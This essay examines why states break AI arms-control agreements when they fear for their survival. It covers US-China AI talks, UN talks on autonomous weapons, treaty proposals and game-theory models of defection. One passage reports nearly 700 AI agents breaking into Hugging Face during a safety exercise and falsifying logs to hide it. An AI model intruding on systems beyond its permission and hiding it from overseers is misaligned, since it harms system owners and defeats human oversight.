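# Why states defect from AI arms-control agreements when they believe their survival is at stake

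## AI arms control in late 2026 and the ways a state can break an agreement

AI arms control is the effort by states to agree on limits to what they build with artificial intelligence or what their armed forces do with it. As with other arms control, governments usually promise restraint in peacetime, but the promise matters most in a war or a crisis, when keeping it can look most dangerous.

Suppose a state has promised never to let a weapon choose and attack a target without a person's approval. A larger neighbour invades and jams the radio links between the defender's drones and their operators. Most of the drones miss, and the front begins to give way. The generals tell the government that the drones already carry software that could finish an attack alone, and that switching it on would save the country. The prospect of sanctions and a damaged reputation would normally discourage a government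 from breaking its word, but this government has to weigh those penalties against the possibility that the state will soon cease to exist.

### Limits on use and limits on development

The promise in that example is a rule on military use. The state can build any AI it likes, but the rule restricts which decisions its forces may hand over to a machine, such as choosing a target or, at the extreme, launching nuclear weapons.

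Limits on development restrict the AI systems themselves. A treaty might cap the compute (the chips and computing power) that anyone may use to train a system, or pause the largest training runs. Such a cap could come under strain even without any fighting. A government might learn, or only suspect, that its rival has begun training a system that could find its submarines or break into its military command networks. Its generals would then ask for permission to train one too.

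AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, which complicates both sorts of agreement. A software setting may be the only difference between a drone that a person controls and one that operates on its own. The chips in a data centre that lawfully serves hospitals and banks could also train a forbidden model. A state with a large lawful stock of chips is therefore partly prepared for breakout, a rapid advance past an agreed limit before the other parties can respond.

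### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers have so far agreed on very little that either could break. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan in War on the Rocks, a site on defence and foreign policy. This commitment limited the use of AI in only that one decision and included no inspections.

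American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI more broadly, and a new series of talks began in September 2026. China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held a dialogue on AI, the first within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Americans call the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". The official texts differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the Chinese State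 Council "in November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The incident channel needs considerable work before the two governments can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for its use would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. In a recent precedent, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

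Lonergan calls the September measures confidence-building rather than arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of AI power between them, or provide for verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other in order to prevent accidental war. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it to talk to the Soviet Union during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

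That record is a fair argument for having a channel. Lonergan thinks well-scoped ones usually improve on having none, but she acknowledges that a state can easily drop them. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would no longer share data on its forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European commitments to share military information. A departure from the expected routine can at least serve as an early warning. But a government gains no weapon by failing to report an AI incident, so the September measures are almost no test of whether a state that feared for its survival would keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage.

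Lonergan doubts that anything stronger is close. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and she sees little appetite among the great powers for any successor. With AI, states would struggle to detect cheating and would be reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. They also do not know how large the military advantage will be, which makes it hard to agree to give it up. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, similarly judged that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

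### The Shenzhen meeting and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On its face this goes well beyond the 2024 statement, because it covers conventional war. Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

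It is hard to establish how much Xi accepted. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set Bessent's account beside the Chinese one, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording is broader and vaguer, and it contains no specific limit on armed forces.

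Bessent's version also has gaps. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. It is unclear what involving a human requires. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval is enough, the invaded state in the earlier example could switch on its drones' software and still comply, as long as an officer had approved the operation beforehand.

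The Shenzhen summit was separate from the promised second round of the AI dialogue. Before the summit, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments then set the second round for 27 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have published an account of it. It may have been postponed, or the two sides may have met without disclosing it.

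Other contacts have continued. American and Chinese defence officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were also due to meet that month, for the fourth time that year. The competition has not eased, though. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

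### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The widest negotiation on military AI takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties ended a five-day review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. They did not agree to make it legally binding. A group of government experts will recommend what legal force it should have, and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that a binding text remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

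Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explained that the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. The month before, in a UN General Assembly committee where no state has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

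The opposition of major military powers matters more here than the number of supporters, because a treaty without those powers would mostly bind states that have less to give up. Still, deciding by consensus has an advantage, since a government that accepted a limit only because others outvoted it would be more likely to abandon it in a war.

### Proposals for binding limits on development

Nothing comparable is under negotiation for AI training, but researchers have drafted possible treaty terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs), monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and track AI chips. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting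 group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has made another proposal, called Plan A.

The Scher draft sets a low ceiling, about a quarter of the computation used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The ban would therefore hold both countries well below what they already do. The draft would also keep any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025) inside monitored facilities and restrict some research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for these measures does not exist. If such a treaty were adopted, defection would be an especially serious problem, because each party would be giving up a capability that it believes might decide its security.

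### Five forms of defection

Defection is any failure to keep to an agreement's limits, and a breach is defection by a state that the agreement still binds. States have five main ways to escape a limit, and they have used all of them against earlier agreements.

| Form | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secret breach | Exceeds the limit and hides it | The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that bans such weapons |
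| Open breach | Exceeds the limit in plain view | Germany announced in March 1935 that it was restoring conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade |
| Suspension | Stops carrying out its commitments without leaving | Russia stopped sharing military data under the Vienna Document in 2023 |
| Withdrawal | Leaves the agreement, usually after notice | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty six months later |
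| Reinterpretation | Stays in, but reads the text so that it permits what others thought it forbade | In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a reading of the same treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based missile defences |

These categories sometimes overlap. A suspension that neither the treaty nor general international law allows is also an open breach, whatever the government calls it, and a strained enough reading of a text can become a breach too. The Vienna Document is a political commitment, not a treaty, so Russia's step broke an undertaking but did not raise quite the same legal questions.

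Which route a government takes probably depends on how much time it has and whose help it needs. The invaded state cannot wait out six months' notice if its army may collapse in three weeks. It might declare the rule suspended until the war ends, particularly if it relies on allies for ammunition and would rather explain its decision to them than have them discover a secret violation. A state that wants to exceed a training cap has more reason for secrecy, since an announcement would encourage its rival to start training at once.

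### Survival of the state, its independence and its regime

A survival threat is a danger that a government believes could end the state, its independence or the regime. The belief need not be correct, because governments act on what they believe.

These dangers can occur separately. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what remained of it. Czechoslovakia kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968, but lost the freedom to choose its own policies. The 2003 invasion of Iraq destroyed Saddam Hussein's regime, but the Iraqi state survived. A rival's lead in AI could plausibly threaten a state's independence without an invasion, if it left the government unable to refuse the rival's demands.

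Rulers may see the end of their regime as equal to the end of the country, and for them personally it may be worse. They can therefore break an agreement over something that most of their citizens would not consider a danger. Lonergan notes that China's leadership views the security risks of AI partly in terms of the safety of the regime and the Communist Party. American officials seem aware of this worry. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said publicly that the United States was pursuing neither the "strangulation of China" nor regime change there, as The Korea Times reported. Beijing has reason to discount such an assurance, because it is easy to give and a later administration could reverse it. But it does address the leadership's fear of being overthrown, which a promise to respect China's borders would not.

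## How a threat to survival changes the payoff from compliance

A government considering whether to break an agreement has to compare what it would get from complying and from breaching, both of which depend on what its rival does. Game theorists call these results payoffs. For an AI agreement, the payoffs suggest that danger alone does little to make a breach attractive, and that it matters much more whether the breach would make the state safer.

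### The payoffs from complying and breaching

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a treaty between a leading country and a follower to pause frontier AI development. Each country either pauses or secretly continues, so each has four possible payoffs: C if both comply, T if it alone breaches, R if both breach, and S if only its rival breaches.

The same variables determine all four payoffs. Y is the value a country places on surviving, leaving aside any advantage over its rival. Z is the additional value of strategic control, which a country gets in full if it advances while its rival waits. If the two stay level, each gets a share x of that control. An AI catastrophe, such as a loss of control over the systems, would wipe out both Y and Z. Its probability is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Developing AI costs c, and pausing costs a smaller amount,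 e.

Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and x at 0.5. The catastrophe probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the costs are 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing.

| Outcome for the country | Formula | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| C: both comply | (1 − p₀)(Y + xZ) − e | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| T: it alone breaches | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| R: both breach | (1 − p₂)(Y + xZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
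| S: only its rival breaches | (1 − p₁)Y − e | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

These numbers come from a hypothetical example. Gan notes that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, and he assumes the ranking of the four payoffs instead of estimating it.

That ranking makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaching, whatever the other does. A state that breaches gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival complies, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival also breaches. Two governments that reason this way both breach and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had complied.

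A survival threat can enter these formulas in two places, with opposite effects. With the values above, the temptation to breach (T minus C) is 0.35Z − 0.1Y − 0.6, or 0.7. A government that cares more about surviving an AI catastrophe has a higher Y, which lowers its temptation. A government that cares more about who ends up in control has a higher Z, which raises its temptation. Doubling Z to 8 triples the temptation to 2.1. If the leadership believes that a dominant rival would end the country's independence, much of what it calls survival belongs under Z. Two governments that both say AI threatens their existence could therefore have opposite incentives, one to comply and the other to cheat.

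The ranking can also change. If a government believed that advancing alone carried more than a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would do better to comply as long as its rival did, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the agreement by making retaliation less believable. Each side is deterred from cheating by the threat that the other will resume its own programme if it discovers a breach. Gan shows that this threat is credible only if R exceeds S, meaning that a country would rather race than sit still while its rival advances. With his values, this condition fails once the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race passes about 53 per cent. In his scenario for AI progress, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk, so the leader would rather keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The threat becomes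 credible only about six months into the pause, when safety research has made a race more survivable.

### How repetition can sustain an agreement

States usually deal with each other more than once, so a government that breaches now faces the consequences later. Gan's game covers a single round of decisions. He suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, but he does not model it. We can make a rough calculation by treating his four values as payoffs that recur every period, though this is a simplification.

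Suppose that a breach brings T for one period. The other side then finds out, cooperation ends for good, and both countries get R in every later period. The discount factor, d, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a government gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Complying for ever is worth C/(1 − d). Breaching is worth T + dR/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

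A government that values next year at least a third as much as this year has reason to comply, although it would cheat if there were only one round.

Political scientists have long applied this reasoning to arms control. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models the same all-or-nothing punishment, known as a grim trigger, in continuous time. Whether cooperation holds in his model depends on the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag, which is the time the other side needs to detect and answer a breach. A "period" in the calculation above corresponds to that lag. If the other side takes five years to respond, the government has to care about payoffs five years away, and the 0.32 threshold becomes harder to meet. Fearon also finds that agreements are easier to enforce when a breach gains little and when both sides would suffer badly without cooperation.

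If both countries raced for only one period after a violation and then returned to the treaty, the punishment would deter less, and the required discount factor would rise to about 0.47. This milder punishment may be closer to how governments behave, since neither side gains from racing forever over a single violation.

Fearon shows that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the party with the worse terms has less to lose. In the AI example, a country that expected only 40 per cent of strategic control would need a discount factor of at least 0.43, while its rival, with 60 per cent, would need only 0.17. War can make a fair agreement lopsided even if its terms stay the same. A ban on autonomous targeting affects two armies equally in peacetime, but in war it hurts an army whose radio links are jammed far more than the army doing the jamming.

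Fearon also argues that governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over limits they expect to be unenforceable, so existing treaties are mostly ones that looked enforceable when they were concluded. Good compliance in peacetime is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the same treaties would fare in a war. He finds that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce, but each side has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will have to live with them for longer.

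It is unclear how much repeated interaction restrains states. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. But Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, observe that history contains cycles of peace, arms races and open conflict, and that lasting disarmed peace is rare. This may be partly because weapons are useful even when nobody fires them. In Fearon's model (*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, 2018), arms also influence how states settle their other disputes, so a state that disarms gives up bargaining power as well as protection.

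This calculation assumes that the victim of a breach can restore the balance by racing, which may not hold for AI. If a breach gave the first mover a permanent lead, the first mover would receive 3.2 in every later period, and breaching would beat compliance at any discount factor. Repetition can therefore protect a limit on AI only if the other side can respond before the lead becomes permanent.

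Where repeated interaction can sustain compliance, the discount factor required rises only to 0.7 as Z, the value a government places on strategic control, grows without limit. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore keep the agreement however much it wanted strategic control, provided it also expected to exist the next year.

### Danger that a breach would reduce

Let h be the hazard, the probability in each period that the state is destroyed while it complies, and let h′ be the hazard after a breach. Both measure dangers from outside the AI programme, such as conquest, and are additional to the catastrophe risks already in the payoffs. Since the state collects future payoffs only if it survives, complying is worth C/(1 − d(1 − h)), and breaching is worth T + d(1 − h′)R/(1 − d(1 − h′)).

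The first case is a danger that the breach would not affect, so h and h′ are equal. This danger has the same effect as impatience, because the government gives less weight to a future it may not survive to see. With d at 0.9, compliance remains the better choice until the hazard reaches about 0.65 per period. Even a government that expected a 50 percent chance of the country's destruction every year would do slightly better by complying.

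Now suppose that a breach would cut the hazard to 0.05. Compliance then fails once the hazard passes about 0.19.

| Hazard while complying | Value of complying | Value of breaching if the hazard stays the same | Value of breaching if the hazard falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17.2 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.10 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.20 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.50 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.70 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |

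A threat to a state's survival therefore undermines an agreement mainly when breaking the agreement would reduce the threat. The invaded state from the earlier example might keep a cap on training runs throughout the war, because a new model would arrive too late to save the front. Facing the same threat, it might abandon the rule on drones within a day, because drones could help hold the front in time.

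A small improvement in safety does not make a breach worthwhile, because the state also gives up the benefits of cooperation. At a hazard of 0.3, breaching is better than complying only if it brings the hazard below about 0.13. A breach can also increase the hazard. If it rose from 0.05 under the agreement to 0.4 in the race that followed, complying would be worth 17.2 and breaching only 4.4. Governments that saw an AI race itself as the main threat to their survival would have a very strong reason to keep a treaty against it.

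### Danger that is still to come

A government can benefit from breaching an agreement now even if the current threat to its survival is low. It may expect its rival to become much stronger and doubt that it could do anything about it later.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) studies the same predicament in war. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some bargain should usually leave both better off, but nobody can make a state keep it. A declining state would accept a promise of good treatment from its rising rival, and the rival would like to give one. But both know the promise would be worthless once the balance of power had shifted, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, so the declining state may attack now to avoid exploitation later.

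Powell calculates how large a shift in power must be to cause war. Each side can secure a certain minimum by fighting, and the surplus from peace is what remains after subtracting both minimums. Bargaining breaks down when the rising state's minimum grows, from one period to the next, by more than this surplus. In the simplest case, with patient states, war follows if the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives the fighting, exceeds the share destroyed. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

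A secret AI programme is usually much cheaper than a war. If a state could lock in its position through a breach that destroyed only 5 per cent of what was at stake, the critical shift under the same formula would be about 5 points. This stretches Powell's model beyond its original subject, but it suggests that states may break agreements over changes in power far too small to make them fight.

The repeated game gives a similar result. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 this period and will rise to 0.4 in every later period if the state complies, but a breach now would keep it at 0.05. If the opportunity will be gone next period, complying is worth about 7.1 and breaching about 9.1, so the government should break the agreement while it is still fairly safe. If a breach would work just as well next period, waiting is worth about 10.3, so the government should comply for now. A government is therefore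 more likely to breach if it believes its chance is about to disappear than if it believes the option will stay open, even when the danger is the same.

The terms of an agreement can themselves cause the shift in power. Powell builds on Fearon's earlier result about states bargaining over territory that is also a source of military strength. As long as each concession changes the balance only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and there is no war. Fighting starts when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance sharply. A treaty that required a country to hand over most of its AI chips at once might look to that country like such a concession.

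Powell also describes a motive that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, so a state may decide that one costly attempt to eliminate the threat is better than paying indefinitely to contain it. A government that has to fund permanent monitoring and a standby AI programme could reach the same conclusion about its treaty.

### The limit on punishment

Even if breaching an agreement would make a state safer, other countries might deter the state by threatening a heavy enough penalty, but it would suffer that penalty only if it survived.

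Suppose that survival is worth V. The probability of destruction is p if the state complies and q if it breaches, and a state that survives after a breach then suffers a punishment that costs K. Complying is worth (1 − p)V, and breaching is worth (1 − q)(V − K). The state breaches when

(p − q)V > (1 − q)K.

With p at 0.4 and q at 0.1, this becomes 0.3V > 0.9K. To deter the breach, the punishment has to be at least a third as bad as the end of the state. It is hard to think of a trade sanction that a government would regard as that bad. Other governments would also have to be willing to impose the punishment on a country that had just escaped destruction.

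The punishment needed to deter a breach depends on the level of danger as well as on how much the breach reduces it. If a breach lowers the probability of destruction from 10 to 5 per cent, a punishment equal to about 5 per cent of the value of survival, V, is enough. If it lowers the probability from 90 to 85 per cent, also a five-point reduction, the punishment has to equal a third of V. A state that expects to be destroyed anyway gives less weight to a punishment it would suffer only if it survived.

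If compliance means certain destruction, p equals 1 and the condition reduces to V > K. Only a punishment as large as the full value of survival can then deter the breach. This holds even if the forbidden weapon has only a 2 per cent chance of saving the country, because compliance offers no chance at all.

### Leaders who gamble when they are losing

The analysis so far has treated the state as a single actor whose only interest is survival. In practice, leaders decide whether to comply, and they can lose power or their lives in a war that their country would survive.

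Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse how citizens can control a leader who knows more about a conflict than they do. Citizens cannot tell whether a decision to fight was wise, so they must judge it by the result, and they remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also leaves a leader who is already losing with no reason to stop, since stopping would end his career. He keeps fighting a war that well-informed citizens would end, hoping his luck will turn, which Downs and Rocke call gambling for resurrection.

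Their subject is the decision to continue a war, but the same logic applies to breaking an agreement. Suppose a country would lose one province if it accepted peace on the present terms, but the state itself would be almost safe. Switching on forbidden autonomous weapons would give it a one-in-ten chance of victory and a serious risk of a wider war. Most citizens would probably prefer the peace. A leader who was certain to fall if he signed it would be in the extreme position described above, where p equals 1. He might accept the gamble despite almost any threat of sanctions, because other people would bear most of the harm from them.

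Leaders don't all face this pressure equally. Prorok (2013), writing about civil wars, argues that leaders whom their supporters and opponents hold responsible for the war are more likely to suffer for poor results, and so have more reason to prolong a losing fight. A successor who inherited the war could end it at less personal risk. By the same reasoning, a new leader might keep an agreement that the leader who signed it was about to break.

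Conflict inside the government can have the same effect even when the country is not losing. In a second model, Powell divides a state into two factions. The faction in power decides whether to fight and must give the other at least a minimum share of whatever the state holds. Winning a war improves the ruling faction's chances of staying in power.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. A unitary state would accept any peaceful settlement that gave it at least 48 per cent of the prize, and its opponent would concede up to 68 per cent. Now suppose the excluded faction's minimum share is a tenth, and the ruling faction has a 30 per cent chance of keeping power in peace and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. For the ruling faction, war is worth 39 per cent of the prize,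 while a settlement that gave the state the whole prize would be worth only 34 per cent. No concession by the other side could therefore persuade the ruling faction to choose peace, even though the country as a whole would be better off with a settlement that its opponent would accept.

Divided authority can also help preserve the agreement if ministries, officers or companies refuse to carry out a breach that serves only the leader.

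### Uncertain odds and the role of allies

Governments never know the probabilities of their own destruction, and modest errors can greatly change the penalty needed to deter defection. If q is 0.1, that penalty is 22 per cent of the value of survival when p is 0.3, and 44 per cent when p is 0.5. Intelligence services could easily disagree about which value of p is right. Other countries could then set a penalty that is ample by their own estimate but far too small to deter a threatened government whose estimate is higher.

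Not knowing the odds can also favour compliance. In the repeated game, a breach cuts the hazard to 0.05 and is worth about 9.1. If a government knows that the hazard under compliance is 0.25, complying is worth 7.7 and it should breach. If it instead thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45, the average is still 0.25, but complying is now worth about 11.1, more than a breach. This is because the state will enjoy the agreement for a long time if the hazard turns out to be small, and a hasty breach would forfeit that chance.

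Better information can then lead a state either to comply or to defect. Powell argues that growing certainty led Britain to war in the 1930s, whereas many accounts of war blame uncertainty. British leaders were unsure at first how much Hitler wanted. They went to war because they became increasingly confident, after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. A government that learned for certain that its rival was close to a decisive AI system might likewise stop trusting the agreement.

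These calculations also leave out allies, who can change both probabilities. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.1, the punishment had to equal a third of the value of survival. If allied troops or ammunition reduced the danger under compliance to 0.2, a punishment of 11 per cent of that value would be enough. Allies could also threaten to withdraw their support. With p still at 0.4, if losing that support would raise the danger after a breach from 0.1 to 0.3, the required punishment would fall to 14 per cent. If it made a breach as dangerous as compliance, no further punishment would be necessary.

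An ally that threatens to stop supplying ammunition if a state breaks the agreement has more influence than a distant country that can only impose sanctions after the war, because the ally's help affects whether the state survives. But an ally that would suffer from the state's defeat may not want to carry out the threat. If the government expects the ammunition to keep coming whatever it does, its allies have made it safer without giving it any more reason to comply.

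## The beliefs that make a breach look necessary or self-defeating

The hazards and probabilities in the previous section are a government's estimates of its own future. For survival to justify a breach, the government has to believe that keeping the agreement endangers the state, that breaking it would reduce the danger, and that no safer remedy exists. The invaded state in the earlier example could be right that its front is collapsing and still be wrong to switch on its drones' software. The software might work too badly to help, or the army might do as well within the agreement by using drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam.

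### Exaggerated dangers

Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, even if it doesn't want to attack them, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with the naval rivalry before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls Grey's argument half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could threaten German colonies and trade.

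Dual-use technology makes the dilemma worse, because a rival cannot tell whether a country bought chips to protect its power grid from hackers or to train a forbidden model.

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) argues that states probably overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed they had given it no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

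MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on misperception describe an attribution error in which states blame circumstances for their own aggressive behaviour and character for that of other states. A government that breaks an AI agreement in desperation will probably think its reasons are obvious, while its rival takes the breach as proof of bad faith.

Good behaviour also attracts less attention than bad. Jervis observes that American officials drew few conclusions from Soviet concessions such as the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria. Compliance with a cap on training runs would be even less noticeable, because it means not doing something. A rival could easily give one unexplained data centre more weight than years of compliance.

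Fear can also be justified. British leaders who tried to appease Hitler badly underestimated him, and Jervis thinks the growing hostility between Japan and the United States before 1941 mostly revealed a real conflict over China. He later argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War either, as Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Governments tend to exaggerate threats, which gives them reason to recheck their fears but doesn't show whether a particular rival is dangerous.

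### Remedies that look better than they are

A government that is right about the danger may still overestimate how much a breach would help. Jervis suggests that the two judgements influence each other. Leaders who see no diplomatic way out and expect their military position to worsen may convince themselves that they can win now, because otherwise they would have to admit that their problem has no solution. By the same process, a government could persuade itself that an untested AI weapon will save the country.

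Leaders can also knowingly choose a poor remedy. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at 50 per cent and its navy expected to lose half its ships. In 1941 Japanese leaders overestimated their chances because they wrongly believed that the United States would accept defeat in a limited war. But Jervis doubts that they needed to expect victory before attacking, given how bad they thought the alternative was.

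Research on individuals supports the same conclusion. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92 per cent took it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000. These were hypothetical choices about money, so they show only that people's willingness to gamble can depend on whether they think they are losing. Politics may strengthen the effect, because, as Jervis notes, the public turns more readily against a government that gives up what the country has than against one that is slow to gain more.

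*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some weaker evidence. The experiment paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned them more immediately. It also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or drew the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

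Both hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so, and when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was fairly robust. The effect of being behind depended on how the researchers built the statistical model, and it applied when both players had chosen safely in the round before. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a catastrophe they shared with their opponent.

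### Alternatives that governments overlook

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. With that option missing, the memorandum naturally favoured construction.

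A government that compares a breach only with remaining vulnerable overlooks its other options. It could ask allies for more help, renegotiate the limit or find a lawful defence. It could also make itself harder to destroy, which would reduce the pressure to react to every suspicious sign. Jervis thinks agreements are safest when a state would lose little if the other side cheated but a lot if cooperation collapsed. For this reason, some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters.

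The equivalent for AI might be to make nuclear forces and their command networks more resistant to AI-assisted attacks. But this takes time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI greatly speeds up the search for weaknesses, a safer remedy could arrive too late.

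### Why outsiders struggle to check a claim of mortal danger

A government that breaks an agreement often says that it had no choice. Other countries can verify part of this claim. Satellites can photograph an army massing on the border, and a retreating front is hard to hide. But it also depends on what the enemy intends and on what would have happened if the state had complied.

Jervis warns that a state's intentions may remain unclear even after historians have opened all its records, and that only war reveals the true military balance. A single outcome also can't show whether an estimate of risk was correct. A government that put its chance of being conquered at 30 per cent may have been right even if nobody attacked.

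States have sometimes asked their adversaries what they wanted, as the United States asked Stalin soon after the Second World War. The answers are weak evidence, because an aggressor would give the same reassurance as a peaceful state. Intercepted messages would be more convincing, but a state that knew its rival was listening could plant false ones.

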